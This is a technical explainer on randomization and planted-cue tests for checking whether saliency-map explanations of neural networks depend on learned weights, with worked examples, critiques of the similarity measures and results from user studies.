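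In a variation, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained. This shows which layers a map depends on. Dembinsky and colleagues report that researchers now also randomize all the weights at once, or work from the bottom layer up.

The label test needs a second network:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7.
2. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled data until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. There is no real pattern to learn, so it has to memorize the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones.
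3. Make maps of the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

If a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stay the same, they cannot depend on the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

### What a failure rules out

Two networks can have the same design but different weights, so that one recognizes wolves by the snow behind them and the other doesn't. A saliency method that ignores the weights produces the same map for both, so someone who sees only the map can't tell which network relies on snow. Such a method can't help with debugging or any other task whose answer depends on the weights.

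A saliency map that ignores a network's weights might still give information about how the network's layers are arranged. Adebayo and colleagues mention that this arrangement lets networks with random weights do useful things, such as removing noise from a picture.

A map that changes when the weights are randomized depends on them somehow, but it may still describe the network wrongly. For example, a program that used the weights to generate random static would produce a new picture every time they changed. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and researchers have since disputed how much a pass or a failure proves.

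### Measuring how much a map changed

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four similarity measures, on which 1 means the maps agree and values near 0 mean they are unrelated.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation without signs | The order of the pixels by size of attribution | Positive values that have become negative |
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive | That both maps outline the same object |
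| SSIM (structural similarity index) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Changes in a few places when both maps are mostly flat |
| HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) | The directions of edges in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels | Reversed signs, and shifts within a block |

Both rank correlations also ignore which pixels are neighbours. If every line in a finely drawn map moved one pixel to the left, a viewer wouldn't notice, but the correlation could fall sharply.

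As a baseline for low scores, gradient maps of 50 photographs were compared with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This shows that not every pair of images scores high, but noise is an easy comparison because it has no structure. Two unrelated maps made of smooth blobs could score much higher.

The result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity, another common measure, of 0.963. But their rank correlation across image patches was negative, and their most important tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses HOG and unsigned rank correlation but leaves out SSIM, on the grounds that structure from the image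 itself can keep such scores deceptively high.

### Results on photographs, digits and clothes

The largest network that Adebayo and colleagues tested this way was Inception v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 stages. They also tested two smaller kinds of network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Before randomization, these classified 99.2% and 98.7% of the digits correctly. The choice between a bell-shaped and a uniform distribution for the random weights made no difference.

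Gradient and GradCAM maps changed in the weight randomization test. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers were randomized. Randomizing one layer at a time gave the same results.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In their maps of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still recognizable after several stages of randomization. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. About half the pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it, which a viewer can't see in a map that shows only the size of each attribution.

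The label test used only the digit and clothing images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps broke up into more separate patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive values to most of a digit, even though the network had learned nothing about digits. In the integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit stayed easy to see. An analyst could mistake any of these for the map of a working network.

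Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made a guided backpropagation map of one X-ray. They then randomized all the network's weights and made a second map, which was virtually indistinguishable from the first. A doctor who found the first map reassuring would have found the second just as reassuring, even though the randomized network could not estimate age.

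GradCAM's pass is one of two verdicts that are less secure than the rest. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top, along with those of the two methods that failed, so its pass rests on other evidence. SSIM may be a poor measure for GradCAM, because it compares small windows, and a map with a few large blobs is flat in most of them.

The failure of guided GradCAM is also puzzling. Its map is the product of the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it has to be zero wherever the GradCAM map is zero, and it should change if randomization changes the GradCAM map. A peer reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its guided GradCAM images looked identical to the guided backpropagation ones, pixel for pixel, even in a corner where GradCAM was zero. The reviewer concluded that the guided GradCAM images appeared to be incorrect. The published paper reports the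 same failure. The evidence against guided backpropagation doesn't have this problem, and a separate theory supports it.

### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Take an image of four pixels and a linear model, whose gradient is simply its weights. Here are the maps under two sets of weights:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
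| Weights A | 4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights B | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Brightness × weights A | 0 | −30 | 100 | 200 |
| Brightness × weights B | 0 | 40 | −50 | 600 |

Ignoring signs, the rank correlation between the two sets of weights is 0. After we multiply each weight by its pixel's brightness, the correlation is 1, because the pixels have the same order in both maps, from pixel 4 down to pixel 1. With signs included, it is only 0.2. Brightness varies far more from pixel to pixel than the weights do, so it determines which products are large, and the weights determine little more than the products' signs.

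Adebayo and colleagues multiplied photographs by two different sets of random numbers, and the products stayed similar even when the random numbers differed drastically. Gradients often look like noise, and when they do, a method that multiplies the gradient by the input may therefore return mostly the input.

Smilkov and colleagues had warned a year earlier that an edge between black and white in the photograph can put an edge into the map even if the gradient has none. And if black counts as zero, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. One reviewer thought this special treatment of zero was the real fault. Giving zero pixels no credit makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means no ink, but less in a photograph, where black is a colour like any other.

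The problem also depends on the data. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) ran the weight test on a weather-forecasting network, including on a forecast for Hurricane Laura. It compared the trained network's maps with those of five randomized copies, and compared both with the input to check directly whether a map mostly reproduces the input. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both did well in this study.

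### A correction for linear models

For a linear model, the gradient is the same at every point between the baseline and the input, so averaging it has no effect:

integrated gradients = weights × (input − baseline)

The formula in Adebayo and colleagues' paper gives half this amount because its integral mistakenly includes an extra factor that averages 1/2 along the path. With the average applicant as the baseline, the correct formula gives the loan applicant the same attributions as SHAP, and they add up to the 8-point difference between her prediction and the average. The printed formula's attributions would add up to only 4 points, which violates completeness.

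The slip does not affect the test results, because halving every attribution changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor the look of a map whose colours are scaled to its largest value.

### Why a random filter finds edges

Some maps show outlines without any multiplication by the input. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one random filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A single row of pixels is enough to show what happens. Suppose the filter multiplies three neighbouring pixels by 1, −2 and 0.5 and adds the results:

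| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result centred here | – | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | – |
| Gradient of the output | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter result is positive at only one position, next to the jump in brightness. Elsewhere the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero except at the three pixels around the edge. In general, a pixel's gradient in this network depends only on which nearby units are on. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly lit area and can change only where the brightness does. A filter with three positive weights would not show the edge, because it would be on everywhere in this row.

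The gradient here is correct, because this network responds only to changes near the edge. One reviewer objected that a network with one convolution is largely an edge detector, so edges in its explanation may not be a fault. The example shows that a map can trace outlines even when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" something similar happens in networks with many layers.

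### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

A theory from the same year explains the failure of guided backpropagation more fully. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, start with a network that has one layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and a final layer of random weights. They prove that, with enough filters,

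guided backpropagation map ≈ the input image

whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

To see why, we can treat one small patch of the image as an arrow, and each filter as an arrow with a random direction. A filter is on if its arrow points less than 90 degrees away from the patch's. The true gradient adds up the filters that are on, each multiplied by its weight in the final layer. Half of those weights are negative, so the filters largely cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights. The remaining filters all point partly in the patch's direction and vary randomly in every other direction, so their average points the same way as the patch. Doing this for every patch rebuilds the picture.

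Small filters matter here because a small patch has few directions to average over. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, roughly a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. When Nie and colleagues tried a network in which every unit takes the whole image as input, guided backpropagation produced only noise. On a reduced image, even 70,000 such units produced a worse picture than 64 filters.

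In a trained network, the map is only a partial copy of the image. The convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, drop patches that lack certain patterns, such as edges, which removes much of the background. The trained network's map therefore differed somewhat from that of a network with all its weights randomized, so it is slightly too strong to say that randomizing the weights changes nothing. But the filtering hardly depended on the class, and randomizing only the layers after the convolutions made almost no difference to the map.

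Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, as one would expect of a method that mainly redraws the photograph.

### An explanation from an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no trained model, so it can't explain one. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector on ImageNet photographs, and its output looked strikingly similar to the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, which had failed the weight test. The edge detector even highlighted parts of the object that seem relevant to its class. A bird's outline includes its beak and wings, and a viewer who expects a classifier to use them will take the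 outline as confirmation.

A saliency map that looks like the output of an edge detector is worth testing, but it may still pass, because a good classifier uses edges too. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method whose maps can look like edge detection by randomizing all the network's weights and comparing the maps for 100 photographs. The correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by about 4%. By contrast, maps from SplitLRP, a new method in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), still had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

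## Interpreting a passed or failed randomization test

Failing a randomization test suggests that a saliency method is unsuitable for debugging, while passing suggests only that its maps depend on the model's weights in some way. Later research has weakened both conclusions. A method can fail because of the choice of test images or because randomizing some layers left much of the network's behaviour intact, and it can pass because its maps are noisy.

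### Images that hide the difference

The test assumes that a trained network and a random one should have different saliency maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this assumption can fail for images of handwritten digits. The background is blank, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The two maps can then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. The problem is less extreme for ImageNet photographs, but many of them also show a single object near the centre.

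In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learned and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over all the tasks an image could belong to:

effect of training on the map = sum over tasks of: probability of the task given the image × (map from the network trained on that task − map from a random network)

The original test used only the ordinary task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the correct map had to differ from a random network's. For one task, they deleted the bottom of half the digits and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to tell which shape, if any, had been added. Both networks were 99% accurate, and each one's maps highlighted the object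 it had to recognize.

They also placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other picture. It labeled about 77% of the pairs correctly. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld think the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

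Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye. It also doesn't address the complaint that guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. A network that must always ignore baboons can learn filters that suppress them, and guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out of its map for any class. Comparing its maps of the same pair for "espresso" and "banana" would have tested this.

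Confounding also can't explain why the plain gradient passed the original test. Both methods were applied to the same networks and images, but only the gradient's maps changed. If the correct maps were nearly the same for both networks, that change doesn't count in the gradient's favor.

### Why noisy maps score well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace part of the gradient's success to noise. SSIM, one of the similarity measures in the original test, multiplies a term for average brightness by this one:

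(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If both maps have a variance of 0.04 in some window, their covariance is 0.03 and C is 0.0009, the term is about 0.75. If the maps are unrelated random noise with the same variance, the covariance is zero and the term falls to about 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove that zero covariance gives the lowest expected score unless the maps are negatively related. The same holds for rank correlation. A method that returned new random noise every time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights.

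Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much like noise. This noise carries over to gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. When one of these methods gets a low similarity score, the tester can't tell how much of the change came from the randomized weights and how much from the noise.

### Why a faithful map can survive randomization

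The original test randomizes layers from the output down, so some lower layers keep their learned weights until the last stage. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the grass. A faithful map therefore leaves the grass dark before and after randomization, which keeps the two maps similar.

Bright regions tend to survive too. A unit in a randomized layer adds up activations from the layer below, each multiplied by a random weight. Suppose every activation in a strong group is at least K times as large as every activation in a weak group. If the strong group's total is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

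1/2 − arctan(K × √(number of strong / number of weak)) / π

With equal numbers and K = 10, this is about 3%, and with nine times as many weak activations it is only 9%. The regions that activated the last learned layer most therefore usually still dominate the output, even though the output has changed.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. They explained the network's predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which can separate the credit passing through the skip connection from that passing through the weights. Only the credit passing through the weights changed much, and it was the smaller part, so the whole map barely changed. To score better on the randomization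 test, a method would have had to describe the network less accurately.

These arguments apply best when some layers keep their learned weights. They don't justify a map that stays the same after every weight has been randomized, as the guided backpropagation map of the bone X-ray did.

### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does badly on tests that randomize the network's weights. But guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when they blurred the 30 patches that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

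The occlusion result may overstate how well guided backpropagation explains the network. Blurring removes edges and texture, which guided backpropagation highlights, so the method may pick the patches that blurring damages most, regardless of what the network relies on. An edge detector might do well for the same reason, but the comparison didn't include one. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces implausible images and that the result depends on how the tester alters them. Five of the six also helped invent LRP, which benefits from their argument, though anyone can check the mathematics.

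They still accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, and never to rank two methods that both pass.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. They call the original the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT. Their *Smooth MPRT* reduces noise before comparing the maps:

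score = similarity of (average map over N noisy copies of the image, trained network) and (average map over the same copies, randomized network)

It also randomizes from the bottom layer up, so that learned features don't survive underneath. Fifty copies were enough for fairly stable results.

On ImageNet, the averaging made gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights, as Binder and colleagues' theory predicts, and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains little of the difference between methods, or averaging removes only part of the noise.

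Smooth MPRT also changes which explanation method is tested. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is SmoothGrad, so a score reported for the "gradient" is a score for SmoothGrad. Someone who plans to show people the raw gradient map needs a score for that map, including its noise.

*Efficient MPRT* drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

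score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with learned weights) / complexity with learned weights

Complexity here means the entropy of a map's values. To compute it, the tester sorts the values into bins, finds the share p of pixels in each bin, and adds up −p × log p. If a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over the four bins, its entropy is 1.39. The score is the increase in entropy divided by the trained network's entropy, which is 0.45 / 0.94, or about 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network has learned nothing, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly.

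This needs only two maps per image, but the bins record how many pixels have each value, not where those pixels are. If randomization moved all the highlighting from a wolf to the snow behind it, the entropy could stay the same and the score would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map.

Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. No method was best on every dataset. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still narrowly beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

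Hedström and colleagues also measured whether the tests' results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under major ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test averages 0.61 over their 16 settings, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. At least one revision beat the original in every setting, though often by less than the variation between runs. The revisions improve on the original only slightly, and none of the three tests is reliable enough to settle a disagreement about methods by itself.

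Every method tested changed at least a little under randomization, so all of them count as passing the yes-or-no version of the test. That version can't separate good methods from bad ones unless the tester says in advance how much change is enough.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

*Hidden Monotonicity* used three similarity measures after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. Lower numbers mean that the map changed more:

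| Method | HOG | Rank correlation with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

SplitLRP fails completely by rank correlation, but its maps changed more than those of DeepLIFT or integrated gradients by SSIM. The two measures can conflict because rank correlation uses only the order of the pixels, while SSIM also responds to contrast. If randomization made the faint pixels fainter and left the bright ones alone, the order would be the same but the picture would look different. The relative ranking of integrated gradients and the gradient also depends on the measure.

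SplitLRP's inventors agree that it is insensitive to those layers and attribute this to the very large gradients that its all-positive weights produce. Its maps from deeper in the network changed slightly more.

The maps in *qZACH-ViT* had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, although their most important patches overlapped only about as much as chance would predict. If the values in two unrelated maps vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 20% of that mean, the expected cosine similarity is about

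1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

So 0.963 may mean only that both maps are fairly even. The test used only four images from each of seven datasets, which is another reason to treat the figures as rough.

### Object detectors

An object detector names the objects in an image and draws a box around each, so a map can explain either the name or the position of one side of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran both randomization tests on detectors. For the weight test they used three detectors and 15 images, and scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a randomized detector's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score was 7:

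| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad versions of both methods got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. The EfficientDet-D0 results support this only weakly, because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and this detector has none. Guided backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0 is therefore the same as the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the choice of method mattered a great deal.

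A similarity score can also rise for an irrelevant reason. Randomizing Faster R-CNN's weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps, and the repeated pattern raised their SSIM scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in one place that every method passes, because every map changed somewhat, and in another that Faster R-CNN fails. Both readings are possible without a threshold set beforehand.

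For the label test, the researchers trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes. Every method's maps differed from those of a properly trained detector, but for some objects they differed only in texture and intensity. The researchers suggest testing each class of object separately.

### Language models

Researchers have also used random networks to check explanations of language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a long list. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept a person can recognize. Since there can be many thousands of latents, they often have another language model describe what activates each one, then score how well the description predicts when it is active.

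Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, latents from the trained and random models got similar scores for how well automated tools could describe them, and the autoencoders reconstructed both kinds of models' activations about equally well.

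A likely reason is that text has structure before any model learns from it, just as photographs have edges. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a latent can be active on one particular word, which makes it easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how abstract the latents are and to routinely include random models as a baseline. Their result shows that a high average score can't establish that a trained model's latents reflect something it learned, but not that those latents are meaningless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

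### Running and reporting the test

*GNN-VIEW*, the weather-forecasting study, is a good example to follow because it compared random networks with each other as well as with the trained one. Maps from two random networks share only the input and the network's design, so their similarity shows how much the two contribute. In the Hurricane Laura example, the trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled each other. The same pattern held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 of the worst forecasts.

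A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose cases where training should change the map, such as photographs with several objects of which only one determines the label.

2. Randomize all the weights at once, with at least five different seeds. Learned features in the lower layers then can't explain why a map stayed the same. Randomizing layer by layer is useful afterwards, to find out which layers the map depends on.

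3. Choose the similarity measures and the threshold before looking at the results. Use one measure that depends on where the highest values are, and keep the signs if they have a meaning. *GNN-VIEW* avoided rank correlation for its maps because most of their values were close to zero, which would have raised the score for no good reason. If the measure depends on scale, follow Binder and colleagues and divide each map by its root mean square instead of its maximum, which a single extreme pixel can determine.

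4. Compare the trained network's map with each random network's, the random networks' maps with each other, and all of them with the input:

| Trained and random | Random and random | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The map mostly reflects the input or the network's design |
| Different | Similar | Training changed the map |
| Different | Different | The map depends on the weights, or it is noise |

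5. If the maps all differ, train the network again from a new starting point and compare the two trained networks' maps. Static would be no more alike for these two than for random networks. Some difference is acceptable, because equally good networks can rely on different cues.

6. Report the number of cases, the spread across cases and seeds, the layers randomized and the score that unrelated maps would get. Give the verdict as "no detectable dependence on the weights" or "some dependence", without ranking the methods that pass. For those methods, add a test of whether removing the highlighted inputs changes the prediction, as *GNN-VIEW* did.

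## Testing explanations on models whose behaviour is known

A randomization test can show that a saliency map depends on a network's weights, but not that the map is right. Checking that requires the correct explanation, which nobody has for a real network. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that getting it would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what people wanted the explanation for. Asking people to rate the maps doesn't solve the problem, because they may give a bad rating to a map that correctly highlights an irrelevant cue the network used, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes.

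Testers can train a network to rely on a cue they have chosen, so that they know what a correct saliency map should highlight. They can also take an ordinary network, remove the features ranked highest in an explanation, and measure how much the output changes.

### Planting a cue

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example in which photographs of cars have a white square in the corner. A network trained with this shortcut classified 98.0% of marked test images correctly but only 63.0% of unmarked ones, so it relied on the square. On marked images, the brightest point of the saliency map fell on the square 96% of the time, and the brightest point of the GradCAM map always fell on it.

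Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a larger cue by pasting every bird in their training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the trained network still gave 97% of them the label of the matching animal. They made maps of 190 images with 15 attribution methods and used the similarity measure SSIM to compare them with an ideal map, which highlights all of the background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

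They also used a more lenient standard, on which every method scored at least 0.78. This standard weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so each method is partly compared with itself. One of the two methods that failed the strict comparison got the highest score, 0.98. The strict comparison is therefore better evidence that most of the methods detected the background.

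The same study tested whether maps can reveal mislabelled training images. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared each affected image's map with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would be little help to someone looking for labelling errors. The maps may still have been accurate, because they show which parts of the image affected the prediction, and those could be the parts containing the dog whether or not it was labelled correctly.

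Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute what the bird and dog test treats as the correct answer. They trained a network on the same data and found that it did well when shown only the backgrounds, only the animals, or both. The 97% figure shows that the background was enough for a correct answer, but the network may have used the animal too. A map that highlights part of the dog could therefore be right about what the network used and still lose points.

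Their remedy is to make every other cue useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each one a new label by tossing a coin. The birds now carry no information about the labels.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark or a change in brightness, to every image with one of the new labels.
3. Train a network. Without the cue it can expect to get only 50% right, so a network that scores above 95% must be using the cue.
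4. Measure the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the region where the cue can appear.

The share of attribution that falls in the watermark's region should be close to 100%. A map that spreads attribution at random gets a share equal to the fraction of the image the region covers, so researchers also need to report the region's size. Attribution to the region still counts when the watermark is missing, because its absence is as informative as its presence.

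Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue and tested five explanation methods on the 70 that passed 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the informative regions, which covered 40% of the image. This was well above chance, but almost a third of the attribution went to pixels that carried no information about the label. Results varied a lot with the kind of cue. The maps often highlighted a watermark that was present but failed to show that the absence of one mattered, so they may explain an X-ray classified as healthy less well than one classified as diseased. SHAP also did better on larger watermarks, which people are more likely to spot without help.

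### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the tester knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would also alert someone who didn't. They used hand X-rays labelled by the child's bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a cue to the images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

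To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did. The table shows how similar the maps were for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate:

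| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: map and ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image: map and ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: maps from the faulty and normal networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps found the tag when it was in the picture. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, although the normal network didn't rely on the tag. A user who sees the tag light up therefore can't conclude that the network depends on it. The blurred background was hardly visible in the maps, even to someone looking for it, and scored 0.13 to 0.21 on the first-row comparison.

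The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. The researchers reason that if the two networks' maps are alike, nothing will alert the user to the fault. By that standard, only guided backpropagation clearly failed, since the other methods gave quite different maps for the two networks. But the comparison doesn't include two normal networks trained separately, so the difference may only be noise. A real user also wouldn't have a normal copy of the network to compare with.

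The stronger evidence comes from their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names. The researchers warned half the groups about possible irrelevant cues.

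People who weren't warned gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any kind of explanation. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group had a median below 3, at 2. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective when the cue is unknown. That is slightly too strong for SmoothGrad, since unwarned people who saw its explanations gave the normal network a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3. But a median of 3 is only a neutral rating, and wouldn't keep a faulty network out of a hospital.

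Their 2020 study, with 54 participants, had a similar result. Median ratings for the network that relied on backgrounds were 2 or 3, depending on the type of map. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. Participants more firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

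An unsuspected cue may be easier to find if it always appears in the same place. In the textbook example, the brightest point of the GradCAM map fell on the corner in 92% of images without the square, compared with 56% for the saliency map. Someone who looked through a few dozen maps would probably wonder about that corner. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tries to make such searches more systematic by grouping maps from many images so that recurring patterns stand out, even when the cue isn't known in advance and varies from image to image.

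### The X-rays marked "portable"

Rudin's example of a network that used the word "portable" in X-rays resembles the hospital tag case. She argues that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have revealed the problem.

She may well be right about this case, because the word is visible and a doctor who saw it highlighted would probably ask why. But that depends on several things the 2022 experiments varied. Someone has to look at X-rays that contain the word, and at maps for the class associated with the word. They also have to regard the highlighted word as a possible fault, which many participants didn't do with the cues they saw. If the network had relied on something less visible, such as a difference in sharpness between two scanners, the maps might have shown nothing unusual.

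If the map highlighted the word, that wouldn't prove that the model relies on it either, because the normal networks' maps often highlighted the tag. It would be a reason for suspicion, which the hospital can test by covering the word on some X-rays, adding it to others, and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Highlighting a watermark that doesn't matter

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined such false alarms more closely. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did. The first network relied on the watermark, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally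 common for both animals. The second network's AUC stayed at about 0.89 on every set of test images.

The watermark received about twice the image's average attribution per pixel in both networks. If attributions reflected the difference between the networks, it should have received much more in the first than in the second. Across five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its relative attribution. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue or had seen it equally often on both animals explained only 2% or 3%.

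Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to whatever stands out in the picture. To check this, they reversed the colour coding, giving dark pixels high values and bright ones low values. The pictures looked the same, but the bright watermark now lowered the attribution of the area it covered in Gradient SHAP, in one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and, in most cases, in integrated gradients. This is to be expected of methods that multiply by the input.

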